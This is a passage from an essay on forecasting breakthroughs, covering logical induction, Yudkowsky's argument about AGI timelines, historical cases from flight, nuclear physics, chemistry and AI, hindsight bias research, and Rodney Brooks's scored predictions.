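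The theorem supports pessimism about forecasting less than it seems to. It rules out any single method that works for every statement in the theory, but it does not set a minimum difficulty for any particular problem. Every theorem has a shortest proof, and some number limits the length of the shortest proofs of all theorems with fewer than a thousand symbols, but we have no general method for finding such numbers. The length of a proof is also a poor guide to how long it takes to find. A computer may produce millions of lines of routine checking in a week, while a two-page proof may take a century to find because it requires a new idea.

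### Probabilities before proofs

A forecaster who cannot get a guaranteed limit may still give good probabilities. For example, a forecaster can give a 10 percent chance that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 without calculating it. The digit is already fixed, so the probability reflects only what the forecaster has not worked out.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, extends this idea to mathematics in general. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities over time. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes the algorithm as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on a given day means that the algorithm gives the statement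 a 50 percent chance that day.

A theorem prover derives new theorems from the axioms and adds them to a list each day. The traders are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits their losses, and sets each day's prices so that together they can make almost no profit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that such probabilities are possible.

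Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only when someone proved a statement, its prices would reflect provability. Logical induction instead values each trader's shares in every possible world that is consistent with what the prover has listed so far, judging consistency only by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a share in a statement costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 40 cents. A trader who buys both pays 90 cents for shares that are together worth exactly $1 in every such world, even if nobody ever settles the question. To stop traders from doing this forever, the sum of the two prices has to approach $1.

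Roughly, the guarantee is that a trading strategy cannot earn unlimited profits if it risks only a limited loss and a computer can carry it out in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in statements such as "this digit of pi is a 7", about a tenth of which are true. A trader who sold one share a day would keep gaining an average of 20 cents a day. The guarantee rules this out, so the prices must eventually fall towards 10 cents.

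The same reasoning applies to theorems. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 as the series goes on, often long before the prover reaches the proofs. The probabilities can therefore be accurate even when the proofs are very long.

The market can also handle its own version of the box with two bulbs, in which traders bet on the statement "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." Traders profit by buying when the price is well below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and by selling when the price is well above 50 cents, because it is then false. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the price converges to 50 cents.

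But the guarantee sets no date by which the prices will be accurate. If the market overcharges for digits of pi for a million days and then corrects itself, a trader who sold one share a day makes about $200,000. That profit is large but finite, so the market still satisfies the guarantee, as it would if the overcharging lasted a billion days.

For Peano arithmetic, no program can even compute when each price will become reliable. The price of a theorem approaches $1, and the price of a statement that the axioms refute approaches zero. Suppose a program could compute, for any such statement, a day from which its price stays within 25 cents of its final value. Anyone could then check the price on that day to separate the theorems, at 75 cents or more, from the refutable statements, at 25 cents or less. Logicians have proved that no program can separate the two, provided that Peano arithmetic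 is consistent.

### Forecasting a field from inside

Logical induction shows that forecasts can, in principle, be good without containing the missing idea. If its market priced "P differs from NP" at 97 cents, a mathematician could not learn from that price how to prove it. The market could even forecast when a proof will appear, because the claim that a particular theorem prover will print one within a trillion steps is also a statement of arithmetic and so has a price.

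But someone can write that statement down only if they know the prover's program. Knowing it is possible for some AI systems that prove theorems but impossible for the people who answered Gasarch's polls. Those people change their plans when they read each other's papers, and nobody has a program that describes what they will do next.

Popper's proof shows that a field cannot write a complete account in advance of everything it will discover. The theorem about proof lengths shows that no general formula can give the longest proof that a statement of a given length might need. Neither result rules out Tarjan's half-life for P versus NP, which doesn't name the missing idea, guarantees nothing, and is unlikely to change what anyone works on. It may still be a bad estimate, but to show that, critics would need evidence about how well such estimates have done.

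## Why not seeing a solution says little about when it will come

A researcher without a half-life like Tarjan's can still ask herself whether she sees how to solve the problem. If she doesn't, she will probably say that the solution is decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, criticised this way of guessing dates in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.

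### The same feeling at two years and at fifty

Yudkowsky argues that people who call a technology fifty years away usually mean only that they don't see how to build it. They would feel the same if it were two years away, so they say "fifty years" in both cases and are sometimes right. Their estimate changes only when they get very close. Three months before the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, he no longer thought nuclear energy was decades off, because he could see how to release it.

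Premises 2 and 3 come from the same essay, where Yudkowsky writes that researchers are unlikely to know which pieces of AGI are missing until they have them all.

He also suspects that solutions tend to feel further away than they are, because researchers judge a problem by how hard it would be with today's tools. In an informal Twitter poll, he asked how many years back one would have to go before one of today's computer science graduates could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks then. The most common answer was five. If that is roughly right, estimates based on present tools will often be too long. But project managers tend to underestimate how long work will take, as with the release dates of video games, so it isn't clear which way researchers err overall.

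Someone who sees no solution may also have considered too few approaches. A technology needs only one approach to work, but Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists assume it must come about in one particular way, find a difficult step, and conclude that it will never arrive. Suppose researchers are trying ten independent approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of success within a decade. An expert on any one of them will rightly expect it to fail, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The real figure is usually lower because approaches share obstacles, and if all ten need the same missing idea, they are hardly more promising than one.

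### The argument in numbers

Suppose again that a forecaster gives an early solution a 20 percent chance and then hears that experts see no route. This time she knows that the solution will come in either two years or fifty. Ordinary experts would have a 90 percent chance of reporting no route if the solution were two years away and a 95 percent chance if it were fifty years away, so their report lowers her estimate only to about 19 percent.

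Now suppose the leading research group can show her a list of the missing parts, with an estimate of the work each will take. Leading groups have such a list with probability 0.5 when the solution is two years away, but only 0.05 when it is fifty years away. The list is ten times as probable in the first case, so her odds of a solution in two years rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or from 20 to about 71 percent.

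These figures are consistent only because they describe different people. A group that saw no route 90 percent of the time could not have a list half the time. An admission from the leading group that it has no list would also be more informative than the same admission from ordinary experts. It would lower the forecaster's probability from 20 to about 12 percent, provided the group would have told her about a list if it had one.

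These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 0.90. Yudkowsky therefore needs historical evidence that experts usually still cannot see a solution shortly before a breakthrough.

An expert who said "fifty years" two years before a problem was solved was not necessarily wrong, because she may have meant an average. If a problem has a 2 percent chance of being solved each year, the average wait is fifty years, and it remains fifty years until somebody solves the problem. Her listeners would be wrong to conclude that a solution couldn't come within two years, since the chance of that was about 4 percent.

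### What the best-informed people know

Yudkowsky also argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. In 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years (Business Jet Traveler, *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*). The brothers had measured more than two hundred wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel in late 1901, but few people besides their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, had seen the results.

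Yudkowsky also gives the example that most people learned that atomic bombs existed from the news about Hiroshima. In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Michael Aird replies that the secrecy was unusual. Harry Truman did not learn of the American bomb project while he was vice-president, and most of the people working on it didn't know what it was for. But Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, so more people expected a bomb than the public's surprise suggests. The best-informed group's lead over everyone else depends on how much the group publishes, and it is probably smaller in most fields than it was in wartime physics.

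Even the best-informed people can misjudge how quickly others will catch up. By January 1908 nobody knew more about flying than Wilbur Wright. Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, held to his earlier prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He had compared Alberto Santos-Dumont's 1906 machine with the machines of 1907 and thought the advance was small. Business Jet Traveler notes that twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman won a prize in France for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre.

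Wilbur could have answered that one lap did not amount to a solution, since the brothers had flown 24 miles in 1905. Nobody can say how his prediction would have turned out, because he demonstrated his own machine in France that August and his rivals could learn from it. They had been much too optimistic themselves. In the same letter, he recalled that two years earlier Santos-Dumont and two other Frenchmen had expected France to surpass the Wrights within three months. (Santos-Dumont was in fact Brazilian, but he worked in Paris.)

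### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The "fifty years" remark comes from Wilbur's speech on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed to telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and said the shock had kept him from predicting anything since. The letter to Chanute, from the same year, shows that his claim to have stopped predicting was a joke or a lapse of memory.

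Another of Wilbur's accounts, reproduced by Mississippi State University, gives no number. He wrote that when the brothers left their camp at Kitty Hawk in 1901, he predicted that men would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". A later retelling changed this to a thousand years. All of these versions are recollections. Aird suggests that Wilbur may have invented or embellished the remark, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast.

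The brothers were probably frustrated, since their 1901 glider had disappointed them, although Chanute assured them that nobody had ever done better. They also knew a good deal about what was missing. They had found that the published tables of air pressure were unreliable, and that in some glides the wing that should have risen dropped instead. They were already considering a vertical tail to fix this.

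In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers in Chicago on 18 September, Wright (1901) discussed that summer's gliding and said that the best available figures for air pressure seemed to contain serious errors. Chanute, who introduced him, said that engineers had long seen the lack of a light enough motor as the great obstacle, and that motors had changed greatly in fifteen years. The brothers ran their wind-tunnel tests that autumn, and by Christmas they had figures from which they could design a wing.

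The story therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that pessimism can be a poor guide to when a solution will come, but it doesn't fit his explanation very well. Wilbur could name several of the missing parts and was still pessimistic, perhaps because he had just learned that he would have to do much of the work himself.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said experiments had proved the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms to be "moonshine". Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) carried a London report of the remark, and the scientific journal *Nature* reported the speech in similar words a few days later.

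Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) defends the remark as perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce power. He was right that the known method would not work, but wrong if he meant that no method ever would. Yudkowsky objects to inferring the second claim from the first.

It is unclear whether Rutherford took that step in private. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon.

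The physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and was annoyed. He looked for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, and thought of a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more and the process would sustain itself.

In the popular version, Szilard had this idea the next morning. Ord concedes that historians dispute the timing and how much of the problem Szilard had solved. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and chemists didn't discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Rutherford's remark therefore came very shortly before an important idea but years before usable energy.

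Rutherford's forecast also helped bring about the discovery that refuted it. Aird thinks this makes the error less surprising, because the idea wasn't about to appear without it. One of his readers replied that it makes forecasting look even harder, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would provoke someone to solve the problem. The reader is right about dates, because anyone who used the speech to estimate when the idea would come would have been badly misled. Aird's point matters more for judging whether Rutherford understood the state of physics in 1933, and the evidence suggests that he did.

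### Fermi's ten percent

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before building the reactor, Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from a conversation that Szilard described many years later. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by calling the chain reaction a "remote possibility", Fermi answered "ten percent".

As Szilard remembered it, Fermi was estimating the chance that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which might make a chain reaction possible. His estimate concerned whether a chain reaction was physically possible, not when anyone would achieve one. Physicists could look for the neutrons in a laboratory, and in the spring of 1939 several groups, including Fermi's own, found them.

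Aird points out that a 10 percent estimate isn't wrong just because the event happens, and that we would need many more of Fermi's forecasts to know whether he was well calibrated. Another reader objected that people who hear an expert say "remote possibility" will be misled whether or not he privately means 10 percent. That objection is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but it doesn't show that Fermi's number was bad.

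Yudkowsky also believes that a year later Fermi said useful power from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. That would be a much better example because it is about a date, but he admits he lost the source.

### How the examples were chosen

Aird's main criticism would stand even if every one of these stories were accurate. Yudkowsky and Ord chose cases in which experts were badly wrong because they wanted to show that this can happen. Suppose that experts have made a thousand confident forecasts about technology. An error rate of 1 percent would produce about ten failures and a rate of 99 percent about 990, so either would easily supply a list of four. The list therefore hardly helps us choose between the two rates.

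Four failures in a random sample of four predictions would be evidence that experts are often wrong. The chance of that result is 1 in 100 million if experts are wrong 1 percent of the time, and about 96 percent if they are wrong 99 percent of the time. Aird quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's complaint that writers who believe in long-range forecasting pick out a few successes, while skeptics pick out a few failures.

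A historian estimating the 0.90 in the example above would need a sample of breakthroughs, chosen without regard to what anyone had predicted, and a record of what experts said two years before each one. Estimating the 0.95 would require problems that stayed unsolved for another fifty years. The famous cases show that experts sometimes fail to see a route shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens.

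A list of surprises leaves out the many cases in which people correctly expected a long wait. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said powered flight was decades away when it was. Most of the people who answered Gasarch's 2002 question about timing were right to expect no solution of P versus NP before 2020. Some of them probably expected this only because they saw no way to solve the problem.

Experts have also been much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. How late the theorem was depends on what counts as important, but OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026 would certainly qualify.

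Simon and Newell were among the best-informed people in their field and had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, but they were wrong to think they could see the route. Their mistake shows why the 0.05 in the example matters as much as the 0.90. If leading groups have a convincing but incomplete list in 25 percent of the cases where a solution is fifty years away, such a list raises the probability of a solution in two years from 20 percent to only 33 percent, rather than to 71 percent. A list deserves more trust if its makers have a record of completing similar lists.

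### Confident forecasts in both directions

Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018) criticises the legal scholar Ryan Calo for claiming that AI is "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human cognition. Calo cited an overwhelming scientific consensus. The essay replies that, before AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, the consensus was that a program able to beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away.

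One wrong consensus about Go does not show that a consensus about human cognition is wrong. But if the experts behind Calo's claim meant only that they did not see how to build such a system, their agreement adds little, because a thousand people who cannot see how to do something for the same reason provide hardly more evidence than one.

Yudkowsky once tested this kind of confidence at a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other suggested a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, the best systems scored between 50 and 60 percent.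 A few months later, a new method reached about 70 percent, still below the level the panellist had ruled out.

Yudkowsky takes the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress in AI. He argues that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name something that will be impossible in two. This is true, but he asked for the least impressive thing that will be impossible in two years, which is harder to name. A woman can be certain that she can't jump over a house without knowing the lowest fence that she can't jump over. The panel's hesitation shows that its members could not locate the limit of the next two years' progress, but they could still have been right to put AGI well beyond it.

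The argument weakens confident predictions that a breakthrough is near as much as confident predictions that it is far off. If experts say "fifty years" in both cases, their saying it is no reason to think the breakthrough is near. Someone who reasons that the Wrights were pessimistic in 1901, that AI researchers are pessimistic now, and that AGI must therefore be two years away ignores the pessimists who were right. Yudkowsky agrees, and thinks the best forecasters probably said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along.

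It also doesn't follow that near and distant dates are equally likely. In the example, the forecaster started at 20 percent and ended at 19, so her final estimate depends almost entirely on her starting one. The argument doesn't provide that starting estimate, so she has to base it on something other than the experts' sense of how far away a solution is.

### Acting before the signs are clear

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks that people stay because they don't want to look frightened, and that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people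 will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists, so anyone who waits for an undeniable sign before preparing will wait too long.

Grace (2021), who studies forecasts of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people seldom wait for such a signal, even in fires. She describes a filmed repetition of the experiment where people who sat with actors stayed even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks concern usually grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each new observation or remark makes it easier for the next person to act.

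Grace gives the ozone layer and genetic engineering as examples. Some scientists were worried about the ozone layer before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported their hypothesis. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. In genetic engineering, a few people's worries about particular experiments led to the Asilomar conference on the safety of the research, although other scientists opposed them until the end. Grace picked these cases because the cautious side won, so they face the same objection as Yudkowsky's. The cases show that people can act on disputed evidence, but not that they usually do so in time.

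Yudkowsky also expects people to be about as uncertain shortly before AGI as they were in 2017, whereas Grace expects the evidence and the discussion to keep changing. Small pieces of evidence can add up. If the forecaster who starts at 20 percent sees three independent signs, each twice as likely when a solution is near as when it isn't, her odds go from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of about 67 percent, though none of the signs would have convinced her alone. But signs are often less independent than they look, and three newspaper articles about the same result, for example, should count as only one sign.

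Grace advises people to read the available signs and correct for the embarrassment that makes groups too relaxed, rather than act simply because no alarm will come. How much certainty they need depends on the stakes. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5 percent, so it makes no difference whether a forecaster puts that chance at 19 percent or 20. Rabi made a similar point in 1939, when Fermi explained that by a remote possibility he meant ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

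## Why breakthroughs are recognised only afterwards

Premise 4 of the argument is that people can read the signs of an approaching breakthrough only afterwards. A newspaper reader in 1902 did not know which of the many people building flying machines would succeed. Readers of a history of flight may find the premise hard to believe because the historian, who knows that the Wrights succeeded, can pick out their progress from gliders to a wind tunnel to a powered machine.

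A breakthrough can look clearer afterwards for several reasons. People who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was. Sometimes nobody at the time has the concepts to describe what has been found. Sometimes people understand a published idea but cannot tell how much it matters until others have built on it. Careful people might avoid the first problem, but the other two would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect.

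### Remembering surprises as expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975, later reprinted in a medical journal as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group estimated the probability of each ending. Four other groups did the same after reading a sentence that gave one of the endings as the true one. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four were misinformed.

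In Fischhoff's study, students who didn't know how a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent, although the Gurkhas had lost. Reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds.

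The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version of the experiment, students who did not know the outcome rated it 4.3, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. These ratings matter more for premise 4 than the probabilities do, because they measure how students judged the signs. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about technology, that people who know the outcome also know what they should have noticed and see only one meaning in each piece of evidence.

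Raising a probability after hearing the result is sometimes justified. Suppose a historian knows of four very similar wars, two of which the hill fighters won. If they win a fifth, she can reasonably raise her estimate for the next one from 50 to 60 percent. To rule out this explanation, Fischhoff gave 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that ending a probability 9.2 percentage points higher than students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

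Later research has mostly confirmed the effect, though it is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more probable than about 65 percent of the people who don't know it do.

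Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. Pinto's 2024 attempt also failed, but its topic and wording are so close to Seda's that the two studies may share participants. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment about the results of scientific studies, which is closer to the subject of discoveries. They found a difference of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

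In his review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it. Letters that scientists wrote before a discovery are therefore better evidence of whether they saw it coming than memoirs they wrote afterwards.

Hindsight bias is too small to establish premise 4 by itself. If physicists had given a discovery a 5 percent chance beforehand, a shift of ten percentage points would lead them to remember 15 percent, not 95. The experiments suggest that histories exaggerate how clear the signs were, but don't show that there were no signs. Fischhoff's students also had a list of the possible outcomes, which a scientist waiting for a discovery usually lacks.

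### Who discovered oxygen, and when

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, wrote about the discovery of oxygen in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the 1770s most chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and that a flame in a closed jar went out once the air could absorb no more of it. Three people have a claim to the discovery:

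- Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, probably prepared the gas first. He published only in 1777, after others had announced it, so Kuhn leaves him aside as having had no influence on what followed.
- Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman, collected the gas from heated red oxide of mercury in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual.
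- Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, repeated the experiment and reported in 1775 that the gas was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this.

Kuhn finds a problem with each possible answer to the question of who discovered oxygen and when. If the discoverer is the first person to hold the gas, Priestley's claim is weak, because his sample was impure and everyone who had bottled air had also held impure oxygen. If the discoverer must also know that the gas is a new one, Priestley fails in both 1774 and 1775, and Lavoisier fails in 1775. Even in 1777 Lavoisier was partly wrong, since he believed until his death that oxygen gas consisted of a "principle of acidity" joined to caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Chemists gave up the principle of acidity only after 1810, and caloric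 survived until the 1860s, but nobody would date the discovery of oxygen that late.

Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing requires recognising both that it exists and what it is. The second step takes time, and often more than one person, when it requires new concepts. He was willing to say that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by 1777 or shortly after, but he thought any more exact date would be arbitrary.

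Chemists in 1774 could not have settled who discovered oxygen by agreeing on a definition of "discover", because nobody yet had the concept of oxygen. Priestley produced the gas that year, but if asked then whether it would overthrow the theory of phlogiston, he would have said no.

Doubt about when a discovery happened matters less in longer forecasts. Someone predicting discoveries fifty years ahead can ignore an uncertainty of three years in their dates. Doubt about what was discovered is harder to ignore. A chemist who predicted in 1770 that somebody would soon produce air with much less phlogiston would have been right by Priestley's account but wrong by Lavoisier's later one, in which phlogiston did not exist.

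### Papers that nobody needed yet

Scientists may have all the concepts they need to understand a paper and still not know that it will be important. Qing Ke and colleagues searched for such papers in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), which covers 22 million papers from more than a century. Earlier studies had chosen a minimum number of years of neglect and a minimum number of later citations, and had found few examples. Ke and colleagues replaced these thresholds with a score, the beauty coefficient, which anyone can calculate from a paper's citations:

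1. Count the citations the paper received each year, from publication to its best year.
2. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the best year's.
3. For each year, subtract the actual count from the height of the line, and divide by the actual count (or by one if there were no citations).
4. Add up the results.

A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year scores zero. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then gets ten in the next year, the line rises by one a year, and the yearly gaps between the line and the paper's citations run from 0 to 9, for a score of 45. If the ten citations come after twenty years instead, the score is 95.

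Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Papers' scores for it form a continuous range, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many high-scoring papers eventually became important in a field other than the one in which they appeared. In one high-scoring paper, from 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. Physicists began to cite it heavily only in the 1990s.

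William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958. It became famous after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making similar sheets. Nobody was working on graphene in 1958, and without that work the recipe would have remained a minor one. It would be odd to blame chemists of the time for missing its importance, since in a case like this there may have been no sign of it.

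The study doesn't show what share of breakthroughs go unnoticed at first, because it started from all papers rather than a list of breakthroughs. Citations also measure how much people use a paper, which may have little to do with new ideas. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) mentions that Göttingen University once owed its good place in a ranking to a single extremely highly cited publication. That publication described a computer program that crystallographers use and cite. Nobody can calculate a paper's final score until after the year in which it is cited most, so a paper that is about to be noticed after twenty years looks the same as one that never will be.

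### The transformer paper

*Attention Is All You Need*, released in June 2017 by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, described the transformer. This neural network design processes all the words of a passage together and calculates how much each should influence the others. The leading translation systems of the time mostly read words one after another, which made them slow to train.

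Their claims were mainly about translation. On a standard test from English into German, the transformer scored 28.4 on a scale that compares machine translations with human ones, more than two points above the best earlier systems. It also needed much less training. They showed that it could analyse the grammar of English sentences, and wrote that they planned to try it on images, audio and video. So they expected it to be useful beyond translation, but they did not predict programs that could hold a conversation or write software. (The title now looks like a prophecy. In 2017 it meant that a translation system could do without the other components.)

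Specialists in translation could see at once that the transformer was an advance, because it beat the best systems on a test they already used. Its wider importance became clear in stages. In 2018 OpenAI and Google trained transformers on large amounts of ordinary text and then adapted them to many language tasks, which soon changed research on language. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few examples, and other researchers showed that transformers could compete with the best systems for recognising images. Most people outside the field heard of the technology only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

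Even a careful reader of the 2017 paper could not have learned the results of 2018 and 2020 from it. The reader might have guessed that the design would succeed, but there were many promising designs, and the conference that accepted the paper gave its best-paper awards that year to three others.

### Brooks's next big thing

On 1 January 2018, about six months after the transformer paper appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about technology. Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, promised to score them every January until 2050. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but he didn't say what it would be.

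In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he was confident AI would have another big thing because it always had. Neural networks had filled that role three times, and heuristic search and Bayesian inference were among the others. In 2018 he had added that somebody was already working on the next one and had published papers about it, and that many earlier claims to have found it would prove wrong.

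If large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT are the next big thing, Brooks was right that the papers existed, but he didn't recognise them. In January 2021 he saw no real candidates. A year later he listed transformers among the ideas that excited people, but thought the language models built on them were "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) reported that in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that people were once again mistaking a new demonstration for a sign that everything had changed. He called "ChatGPT and friends" the indisputable next big thing only in his next review (Brooks, 2024).

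Brooks's record is better evidence for premise 4 than most stories about experts, because he wrote down what he thought each January and hindsight could not alter it. But it covers only one man, who made his predictions to dampen what he saw as hype. Other people, he complained, were excited about transformers in 2022, and they turned out to be nearer the truth. Without a similar record of their opinions, it is hard to tell whether they had recognised signs of a breakthrough or were excited about most new things.

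Brooks also changed his mind about less than it seems. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, written in 2023 when the technology had become "all the rage", he repeated his advice to calm down and expected some valuable tools and a good deal of damage. Someone can score a technology as generally agreed to be big and still think most people overrate it.

*Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes him looking back on the prediction, and Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) mentions it in a column praising his record. But whether it came true depends on what people count as the emergence of the next big thing:

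| What counts as the emergence | When it happened | Score for "2023 to 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer paper | June 2017 | Wrong, because it came before the prediction |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Too pessimistic |
| The release of ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Too pessimistic by a month |
| General agreement that language models matter | 2023 | Correct |
| An agreed successor that is not a form of deep learning | Not by late 2026 | Undecided until the end of 2027 |

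Brooks's wording favours 2023, because he predicted general agreement on the idea rather than the idea itself. But he also wrote "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. In 2022 he complained that all the candidates were derived from deep learning, and said that if nothing else turned up he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". More recently, his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes language models as the latest result of sixty years of research on neural networks, which makes them sound like an extension of deep learning.

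He has since added a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where people seem to have achieved something earlier than he predicted, but what they delivered isn't what they had promised. His example is driverless taxis that still need help from remote human operators. A prediction of something beyond deep learning is hard to score for much the same reason if a form of deep learning fulfils it.

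Brooks could have avoided some of these problems by naming a judge and a test in 2018. He might have predicted that by 2027 most papers at a certain conference would use a method that no textbook of 2017 described. That prediction would be easier to score, but it might miss the breakthrough. Any test has to use the concepts of its own time, and the discovery may make those concepts, and so the test, meaningless, as with the chemist predicting air with less phlogiston.

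### Breakthroughs that people recognised at once

Some discoveries have been recognised quickly. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted that an unknown element, about six times as dense as water, would fill a gap below aluminium in his periodic table. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium in France, and Mendeleev identified it as the missing element within months. Lecoq first measured a density of only 4.7 times that of water. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9.

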